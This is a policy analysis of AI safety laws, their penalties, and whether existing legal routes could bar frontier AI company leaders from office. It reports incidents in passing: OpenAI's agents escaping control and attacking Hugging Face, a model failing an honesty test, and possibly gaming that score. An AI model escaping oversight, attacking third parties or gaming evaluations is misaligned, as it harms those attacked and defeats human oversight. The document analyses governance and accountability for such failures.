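New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the duties close to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

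Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company does not violate the Act merely by breaking its own safety framework. But many developers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the Code calls for them to write a framework and carry it out. A company that ignored its framework would lose that evidence of compliance, and the European Commission could then ask whether it had met its duties under the Act.

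| Law | Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Maximum penalty on the developer | Enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not in itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

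There is little enforcement to report. New York's law does not yet apply, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in eleven months. This could mean that companies are complying, that violations are hard to see from outside, or that the attorney general's office is still building its first case.

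California has one advantage in finding violations, because SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that the RAISE Act and the AI Act don't have this protection, although the EU already has strong general rules for whistleblowers. If a company secretly skips a test, an employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities.

### What the fines cost

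Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million in under eight minutes. The table applies the same rate to other maximum penalties and shows what each would cost the chief executive in the earlier worked example, who owns 2% of the company. Two rows use the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

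| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Cost to a 2% shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes | $20,000 |
| A repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 23 minutes | $60,000 |
| One FRONTIER Act violation lasting three weeks | $21 million | Under 3 hours | $420,000 |
| Defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order for 45 days | $450 million | Two and a half days | $9 million |
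| EU maximum on turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days | $40.8 million |

In the worked example, the executive gained $20 million by skipping the test, which implies that shareholders as a whole gained $1 billion. The EU maximum is the only penalty in the table that exceeds this total, so it would also give the other shareholders a reason to insist on the test. Under SB 53, the state would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations to reach the EU maximum.

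The EU's formula uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum fine can lag well behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast. The $68 billion in the table assumes four quarters like Anthropic's latest. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would produce a maximum fine of about $168 million, less than a tenth of the maximum in the table.

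All these amounts are maximums. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and a first fine under any of the laws could be far smaller. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which may worry a developer more than a fine. The company would lose sales while the measure lasted, but the same people would still be in charge.

### Bills before Congress

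The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn companies' safety frameworks into federal obligations. A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. The federal government would set minimum requirements, and a company could not weaken its framework below them. As in California, though, it would have 30 days after a material change to explain the change.

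Under the July penalties described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would pay up to $1 million per day for each ordinary violation. Both the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek the money. A daily penalty suits a continuing breach, such as leaving an untested model on sale. It penalises a one-time false statement less, unless a court counts every day that the statement stays uncorrected.

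The July version also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model, or stop using it internally, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, puts the maximum criminal penalty at a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

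The criminal fine is a tenth of the civil penalty for a single day, so it hardly matters to a large company. The prison term matters more because only a person can serve it. The bill imposes its duties on the "frontier developer", which it defines as an entity, leaving some doubt about which people could be prosecuted. Under general federal law, however, anyone who wilfully causes a federal offence faces the same punishment as the offender. A chief executive who knowingly ordered staff to ignore an emergency order would be the obvious defendant, but the July provisions set no personal penalty for one who released a model three weeks early with no order in force.

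These penalties may be out of date. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties of this kind, including those in SB 53. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised version also has no binding federal safety standards.

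Two newer proposals go further in controlling what companies may release. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated such licensing for powerful models in 2023. However, the Act would license models rather than executives, so a company that lost approval for one model could submit another under the same chief executive.

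The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that failed federal safety standards, and government officials could limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as hacking another company during a test. SB 53 leaves this kind of harm to ordinary liability law. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

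For enforcement, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors emphasise "civil penalties for violations" and emergency powers over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the source of that phrase, does not say who would pay the penalties. Hashim and colleagues mention no sanction on individuals in any of the three bills, but their article is a short comparison that does not list every penalty, so this is only weak evidence that the bills contain no such sanction.

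Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants to prevent "catastrophic harm". Such an order could take effect much faster than barring a leader from office, but it would not remove the person who chose to release the model.

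Other federal drafts also rely on daily fines. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers submit their systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them. Its penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisTrack's summary. Because that figure is a minimum, the fine could be large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

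### A California proposal to make executives pay

Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, proposed the most detailed plan for personal sanctions. His ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have created a state AI safety commission with power over frontier companies. In January 2026 he submitted the amended text to California's attorney general and requested the official title and summary that a petition needs before anyone can sign it. The measure does not seem to have reached the November ballot.

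The proposal would have applied to "covered executives", including chief executives, presidents, technology chiefs, chief scientists, every director or trustee, anyone who owned more than 5% of the company, and anyone with practical authority over a covered system's development or safety. A founder who resigned from the board but kept a stake above 5% would still have been covered, much as British law reaches shadow directors.

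Executives who "knowingly authorize or fail to prevent violations" would have been personally liable for up to $1 million per violation and would have had to give up their compensation for the period of the violation. The wording does not make clear whether an executive had to know about a violation to be liable for failing to prevent it. If knowledge was required, the measure would have given leaders the same reason to avoid bad news as the nuclear regulator's rule on deliberate misconduct does.

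A personal fine of $1 million may be too small for this industry. If the executive in the worked example earns $10 million a year and the violation lasts three weeks, the lost pay would be about $575,000. The total penalty would be roughly $1.6 million against a gain of $20 million, so it would not deter the violation even if punishment were certain. Founders also tend to make their money from shares they already own, which the measure would have let them keep, and it did not forbid the company to reimburse the fine.

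Prison was the heavier threat. Three acts would have carried two to six years if the person did them wilfully and knowingly:

- expanding an AI system's capabilities in defiance of an emergency order, where this created a substantial risk of catastrophic harm;
- making materially false statements to the commission about capabilities or safety mechanisms;
- destroying or hiding evidence after the commission had told the company to keep it.

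The second offence would have covered a leader who told the commission that the company had run a test when it had not. If the company had skipped the test and admitted it, the only penalties would have been financial.

The company would have faced much larger fines, based on its California revenue during the violation. The maximum was 20% of that revenue for defying a delay or emergency order, and 15% for a material breach of its protection plan, the measure's equivalent of a safety framework. A company with Anthropic's revenue that earned a tenth of it in California could have been fined up to $58 million for a three-week breach of its plan. Employees who supplied original information would have received 15% to 25% of any penalty that exceeded $1 million. Their share of a $58 million fine would have been at least $8.7 million, which would have given them a strong incentive to report a chief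 executive.

Oldham also tried to reduce the gain from cutting corners, whereas barring leaders from office increases the loss. The commission could have delayed a company with poor protections for up to 180 days to stop it from getting ahead of a certified rival with better ones. It could not have delayed the whole industry at once, so at least one company would always have been free to continue.

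The measure's only bar would have stopped former commissioners from taking a job with a frontier AI company for five years. Any who did would have committed a misdemeanour and had to hand over what they earned. So Oldham was willing to exclude people from the industry to prevent conflicts of interest, but an executive who had served a prison sentence for lying to the commission could have returned to running an AI company.

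### No known proposal for a bar

No bill, model law or scholar seems to have proposed barring AI company leaders from office for safety failures. The tougher proposals, such as Senator Sanders's plan and ControlAI's bill, tend to go straight from fines to prison. A 2024 model law from CAIP, a US campaign group, combines civil and criminal liability with emergency powers, according to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*.

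The lack of proposals to bar company leaders from office does not show that anyone has considered the idea and rejected it. One likely explanation is that the American laws grew out of companies' own published frameworks, so they naturally target the company that wrote the framework. Legislators also copy one another. The Future of Privacy Forum shows that the definitions in the Great American AI Act largely follow those in the state laws. Penalties on the developer are easy to copy along with the definitions.

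A prison penalty may also be simpler to draft than a bar. A criminal offence can rely on existing courts, rules of evidence and sentencing practice. A bar from the AI industry needs a definition of the industry, a list of forbidden posts, and a way for barred people to return. Brokers and nuclear workers were already in licensed industries when their regulators began barring people, so licensing had settled most of these questions. AI has no such licence, but one could be added to the model approvals that the MONITOR Act would introduce, because the regulator could also ask who is in charge of the models.

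Legislators may also assume that company or securities law already allows a court to remove a chief executive who deserves it.

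## Which existing bars could reach the head of a frontier AI company

No known law allows someone to be barred from office simply for breaking an AI safety promise. A case against an AI chief executive would therefore have to rely on a law written for another kind of misconduct. A hypothetical example shows how well the existing laws fit.

An American company promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive orders staff to skip the test and release the model. The chief executive then says publicly that the company ran every promised test.

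In the simplest version, the company is private and operates only in the United States. It has sold no shares on the strength of the false statement, and nobody is hurt. Each of the other versions adds one fact:

- investors buy shares after the chief executive repeats the claim to them;
- the company has a UK subsidiary, which sells the model to British customers;
- a criminal uses the model to make a weapon, and people die.

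California could fine a large enough company under SB 53 in all four versions, but SB 53 has no penalty for the chief executive.

### Disqualification in the UK

The UK could not bar the head of the purely American company. Its disqualification law covers a foreign company only if a British court could wind it up. That generally requires a real connection with the UK, which misleading American investors would not create.

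The UK bar could reach the chief executive through a UK subsidiary. The chief executive may sit on the subsidiary's board and, if not, could still count as a shadow director. Because the subsidiary is solvent, the government would have to use section 8 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 and show that the chief executive was unfit.

Unfitness is the harder element to prove. Coulson explains in *Director disqualification in the UK* that "ordinary commercial misjudgment" does not make a director unfit, although gross negligence or total incompetence may. A chief executive could defend the skipped test as a judgement about risk, and some experts would probably agree. The false statement is much harder to defend, because disqualification cases often involve a lack of commercial honesty. The government would also have to connect the conduct to the subsidiary. Its case would be much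 stronger if the subsidiary had repeated the claim to British customers or officials than if the chief executive had made it only in California.

Only the government can bring such a case, so an employee or a worried customer could only complain to it. But a British judge could give more weight to deterrence than an American judge who follows *Patel*, so a chief executive could not rely on a clean record alone to avoid a ban. Coulson quotes a 2021 judgment, *Rwamba*, in which the judge treated deterrence as part of protecting the public.

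A disqualified chief executive would have to leave the subsidiary's board and stop managing the subsidiary, but could probably go on running the American parent. Disqualification would have a much greater effect at Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, because its leader could hardly do the job without taking part in the management of a British company.

If people died, a criminal conviction could be another basis for disqualification. Because foreign convictions can count, an American manslaughter conviction might lead to disqualification in Britain even if the company had no subsidiary there. The disqualification would add very little to an American prison sentence.

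### The SEC bar

To have a leader barred, the SEC has to prove securities fraud and unfitness. In the simplest version of the case, nobody has bought or sold shares because of the false statement, so there is no securities fraud. Adding a UK subsidiary or a death to the case would not change that. But frontier AI companies raise money so often that a false public claim about safety could soon reach someone deciding whether to invest, which might provide the missing element.

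When investors have been misled, most elements of securities fraud are present. The statement was false, the chief executive knew it, and people bought shares after hearing it. The SEC would still have to show that the statement was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The defence could argue that investors would have welcomed an earlier launch. The SEC could reply that the company hid a breach of California law and the risk of fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

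The SEC would probably name the chief executive as well as the company. According to its 2025 results, reproduced on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, nearly nine in ten of the standalone cases it filed under its new leadership included charges against individuals. In February 2025 it also set up a unit whose responsibilities include securities fraud involving AI.

But even a lifetime bar would let the chief executive keep running the company while it stayed private. The company could not list its shares with that person in charge, so investors hoping to sell after a listing would have a strong reason to demand a new chief executive.

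### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic filed to list on Nasdaq on 26 October 2026, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that its shares were trading by 20 November. Anthropic now has to report to the SEC, so an officer and director bar would force its chief executive out of that post.

Listing also makes fraud easier to prove. At a private company, the SEC has to connect a false statement to a particular sale of shares. A listed company's shares trade all day, and courts accept that a public statement can deceive the people trading them. A sharp fall in the share price when the truth came out would be good evidence that investors cared about the skipped test. The chief executive would also have signed for any false safety claim in the company's certified reports.

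A leader removed from office could keep their power over the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic common stock, only one of which the public can buy. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Founder LLC holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Its members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other founders. An SEC bar does not stop anyone from owning or voting shares, so a barred founder could stay in Founder LLC unless its own rules required them to leave. Even if one founder left, six would remain, and the founders lose control only if their number stays below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026).

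A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The board could therefore choose a successor who did not simply follow the barred founder's wishes. Mowshowitz (2026) is less confident in the trust, concluding in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

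Other frontier developers are within the SEC's reach. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX listed in mid-June 2026, according to MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026), and the Miami Herald reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is part of SpaceX. A full bar on Musk in 2018 would have left him free to run SpaceX, but today it would force him out of his posts at both SpaceX and Tesla. OpenAI had reportedly hired banks for its own listing by June.

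The bar's reach is less clear when the AI developer is only one part of a listed group. SEC rules treat the head of a subsidiary as an executive officer of the parent if that person makes policy for the parent. The head of an AI division might argue that they make policy only for the division, so the bar does not cover their post.

### Why FINRA has no power over the case

FINRA has power only over brokerages and the people who work for them, so it could not open a case in any of the four versions. Listing the company's shares would not change this, because FINRA's members include the banks that sell new shares, but not the company issuing them.

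FINRA's rules would suit the case quite well if they applied, because it can bar a broker for dishonesty even if no investor lost money.

The version with deaths could produce an absurd result, because a felony conviction would bar the chief executive from working as a stockbroker for ten years, but no similar rule would stop them from returning to an AI company after prison.

### What the victims' families could win

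When people die, the most obvious American remedy is a civil claim for damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI developers already have a duty to take reasonable care. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and skipping a test that most rivals run would be such a failure.

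The company could blame the criminal who used the model. Courts often accept that defence if the misuse was unforeseeable, but the company could hardly claim that, because it had promised a test for exactly this danger. The result might still vary by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the question to whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, which states treat very differently.

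Damages can be far larger than the fines in the AI safety laws, but the company usually pays them and the case can take years. A court that awards damages does not normally remove anyone from office. So in the version with the most harm, American authorities gain no obvious new power to bar the person who gave the order, unless prosecutors win a conviction and the judge restricts that person's future work.

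### New York and the case against Donald Trump

Under Executive Law section 63(12), New York's attorney general can sue over repeated fraud or persistent illegality in business, whether or not the company sells shares. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so one false statement to many customers could qualify. From January 2027, breaking the RAISE Act could also count as illegality. The invented company would only need to do enough business in New York for a court there to hear the case.

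The best-known use of section 63(12) is the civil fraud case against Donald Trump over inflated asset values that his company reported to banks and insurers. In February 2024 a judge ordered Trump and other defendants to pay nearly $364 million plus interest, a total that had grown to about $527 million by August 2025, according to CBS News. The judge also barred Trump from serving as an officer or director of any company in the state for three years, and two of his sons for two years.

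In August 2025 an appeals court threw out the money penalty as an excessive fine under the US Constitution but left the bans in place. The constitutional limit applies to fines, not to bans on holding office, so a ban could survive when a very large fine does not. That would be an advantage in AI, where a fine has to be enormous to matter.

The ruling is weak authority for the idea that courts are more likely to uphold bans than fines, because the five judges could not agree on whether Trump was liable. The New York State Bar Association (2025) explains that four of them signed the final order so that the parties would have a decision they could appeal. Only two thought that the attorney general had proved her case but that the penalty was too severe, according to Fortune (2025).

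Both sides appealed to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, according to its decision on a minor motion in *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026). The attorney general wants the money penalty restored. Law & Crime reports that Trump asks in his brief for the bans to be overturned too. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. Fortune reported that the bans had been on hold during the first appeal and could stay on hold, so a three-year ban from early 2024 had achieved very little by August 2025.

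The Trump bans also covered only companies in New York. Under a similar ban, the chief executive of an AI company incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco might lose only a post at a New York subsidiary.

Courts can go further and ban someone from a whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), New York and six other states sued Martin Shkreli, who had raised the price of the drug Daraprim from $17.50 to $750 a pill and blocked cheaper versions. In January 2022 a federal judge barred him for life from the pharmaceutical industry and ordered him to pay $64.6 million. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2024. This is the nearest American precedent for barring a chief executive from an industry where executives need no licence. But the ban rested on competition law, which releasing an untested model does not by itself break.

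### Charity law and the OpenAI trial

State attorneys general also supervise charities and can ask courts to remove their leaders. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who led the National Rifle Association (NRA) for decades, had misused its money. He had to repay $4.3 million, and the court barred him for ten years from serving as an officer or director of the NRA or its related bodies.

LaPierre lost his appeal on 2 June 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Courthouse News, the judges held that the repayment was not a fine because it compensated the NRA for its losses. They also rejected the argument that the ban restricted his freedom of speech, since he could remain a member and speak in public. An AI chief executive might make a similar argument, which would probably fail for the same reason.

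An order to pay money was easier to defend in LaPierre's case than in Trump's because the court could identify a loss and order LaPierre to repay it. Skipping a safety test causes no measurable loss until something goes wrong. A large payment ordered before then would look more like Trump's penalty than LaPierre's, but a ban would not have this problem.

The ban on LaPierre covers only the NRA, so he could lead another charity. Charity law would not apply to the invented company, because it is an ordinary business. But a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware already oversee its promises on safety. If an OpenAI leader who sat on the foundation's board ignored those promises, an attorney general could argue that the leader had breached their duty to the charity.

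Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something similar without an attorney general. He accused the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed, up to $150 billion paid to the foundation, and the for-profit business dismantled.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), she told the court there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

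As a result, nobody decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, or whether a court could remove them if they had. The judge was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the verdict came. If Musk had won everything he asked for, Altman and Brockman would have lost their jobs at OpenAI, but they could still have joined or founded another AI company immediately.

### Orders that follow an executive to a new firm

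The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and against an executive who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. The hypothetical chief executive took part and had that authority. The FTC would have to show that the false claim was likely to matter to customers, which would be easier to show for a hospital or bank buying the model than for someone using it to write emails.

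In 2022 the FTC accused the alcohol delivery service Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of security failures that exposed the personal data of about 2.5 million people. The final order in January 2023 applied to Rellas personally. If he becomes chief executive, majority owner or a senior officer responsible for security at another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he has to make sure it has a proper security programme.

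This is milder than a bar because Rellas can take any job. But it still applies when he changes firms, and it covers private companies, which the SEC bar does not. An AI version could require the chief executive to run dangerous-capability tests, and publish the results, at every AI company they later lead. It would let an able manager stay in the industry and would directly address the failure that led to the case.

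The FTC has also used outright bans. In 2021 it banned Scott Zuckerman, the chief executive of the company behind SpyFone, from the surveillance business. SpyFone's app let people secretly monitor someone else's phone. In 2025 the FTC refused his request to lift the ban.

Such an order against an AI leader looks legally possible in all four versions of the case, but the FTC may not want one. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. The next administration could view the same powers differently.

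### Cybersecurity law in Europe and data law in China

Two laws are closer to technology governance than any of these because they let authorities remove managers over how a company runs its systems. One is the EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on cybersecurity in important industries. It applies most strictly to "essential entities", which include large energy companies, hospitals, cloud providers and data centres. An AI developer could qualify if it also ran a large cloud service in the EU, though AI development itself is not on the list.

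NIS2 allows a ban on managers only as a last resort. An authority must first order the company to fix a problem and, if that fails, set a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can temporarily ban the chief executive from managing that company, either directly or through a court, depending on national law. The ban ends when the company fixes the problem.

This design avoids some weaknesses of other bars. The authority does not have to prove what the chief executive knew about the original failure, because ignoring a formal deadline triggers the ban. The chief executive can also end the ban at any time by making the company comply. A similar AI law could keep a chief executive out of office until the company had run the missing test. It would not bar a leader who skipped a test, released the model, and then ran the test as soon as an authority noticed.

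NIS2 itself would not cover the invented case, because a test for dangerous capabilities is not a cybersecurity measure and nobody in it has defied a deadline. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. No authority seems to have announced a ban on a chief executive under the directive so far.

China's *Personal Information Protection Law*, in force since November 2021, lets authorities at provincial level or above punish managers responsible for serious misuse of personal data. The authorities can fine these managers between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. They can also ban the managers for a period from serving as directors, supervisors or senior managers of related companies, or as data protection officers.

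In the best-known case under this law, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in July 2022 for breaking this and two other data laws. It fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, the maximum for an individual, but announced no ban on either. If the regulator did not use the power in so large a case, other managers have little reason to expect a ban. There seem to be no published bans on executives of major technology companies under this law.

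The invented case would not trigger the Chinese law either, because skipping the test does not misuse anyone's personal data. Chinese AI companies handle a lot of personal data, so their leaders could be banned under this law for a privacy failure, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

### The routes compared

The false statement matters more than the skipped test under nearly every law that could apply. If the chief executive had announced that the company was dropping the test, the SEC and the FTC would have had almost no case, and the British government would have had a much weaker one. The table assumes that the chief executive lied, and that the company is unlisted and no charity controls it.

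| Route | Trigger | Reach | Private company | Investors misled | UK subsidiary | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK disqualification | Unfit conduct or a conviction | Management of UK companies | No, as there is no UK connection | No, for the same reason | Possible, but the parent company's post is probably safe | Possible after a conviction |
| SEC bar | Securities fraud and unfitness | Posts at reporting companies | No, as no investor was deceived | Possible, but the post is safe until the company lists | No | No |
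| FINRA bar | Breach of brokerage rules | Brokerage jobs | No | No | No | No |
| New York section 63(12) | Repeated fraud or illegality | Companies in New York, in Trump's case | Possible if it deceived New Yorkers | Possible, with a stronger case | Possible if it deceived New Yorkers | Possible if it deceived New Yorkers |
| Charity law | Breach of duty to a charity | That charity, in LaPierre's case | No | No | No | No |
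| FTC order | Deceiving consumers | Future firms too, if the order covers them | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| NIS2 | Missing a deadline to fix cybersecurity | The same company, until it complies | No | No | No | No |
| China's data law | Serious misuse of personal data | Senior posts at related companies | No | No | No | No |

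## Would a bar change the decisions of AI company leaders?

Existing bars would seldom remove the head of a frontier AI company, so legislators who wanted to threaten leaders with removal would have to create a new bar. Whether it would change a leader's decisions depends partly on how AI companies fall short of their safety commitments in practice. In the best-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026, a court would often have struggled to identify one person who had clearly broken a specific promise.

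### Four disputed commitments

xAI came closest to a clear breach. In August 2025 it published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, thinks loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do.

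xAI does not seem to have said who approved the release. If the framework had been legally binding and made no exception for coding models, a bar could fairly have applied to any leader who knew both the limit and the score. But California's SB 53, which makes companies follow their frameworks, took effect only in January 2026.

OpenAI's first dispute under that law was about the wording of its own safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's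 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

Several outside critics thought the rule's wording was clear. Even if they were right, an executive who had followed the experts' reading would have had a good defence. A bar would have been unfair without evidence that the experts had deliberately misread the rule to suit the launch date.

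The dispute over OpenAI's models became more serious in July, when the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had pledged to halt development of any model that reached "critical" risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached it. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the critical level on a plain reading of the pledge, but accepted that the wording was open to dispute.

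California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state wants a court to order changes to the business and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

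The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities but no executives, though it leaves room for up to 100 unnamed defendants. In it, the Attorney General blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, but doesn't say who decided to run the tests in a weak environment. If the state proves its case, a bar might be fair for a leader who knowingly gave false assurances about monitoring, but it would be much harder to justify for one who only failed to notice the escape.

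In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to the policy document, which PC Gamer quotes, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

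Anthropic made this change to its Responsible Scaling Policy as a company and gave its reasons, so nobody deceived the public and there was no obvious individual to bar. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. Punishing the open change would give other companies a reason to break their commitments silently. But changing the policy first doesn't make a model that the old policy would have held back any less dangerous.

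### Would anyone notice, and could they prove it?

Anyone can detect some breaches by reading what a company publishes. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate framework to comply with SB 53, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and pointed to its older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

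A missing evaluation is harder to detect when the company says that an old one still applies. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on one benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gallagher suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google had waited several months to release it, outsiders might never have connected the two.

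Sometimes the company itself does not know about a safety failure. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The state still moved quickly by the standards of most bars. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the attack was famous and its victim knew about it, neither of which would usually be true of a skipped test.

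Precise promises are easier to enforce. A court could compare xAI's 50% limit with a score of 71.9% in minutes, but it might need weeks of expert evidence to decide whether an OpenAI model was "critical". A precise limit also gives the company a target. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made its models more honest, or it may only have worked on the score.

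Even a proven breach has to be traced to a person. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over harm to ChatGPT users, seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It alleges that he personally directed safety policies and chose which features went into production. No court has tested those claims. Such cases are easier to bring against chief executives who take a close interest in their products, but even they may know nothing about a badly sealed test environment.

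Petrin describes how American courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. A company can then be liable even if nobody in it knew enough to be at fault. A bar could not fairly work that way, because it applies to an individual. So when knowledge is scattered across a large company, it may be possible to fine the company but not to bar any of its leaders.

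### What a founder would lose

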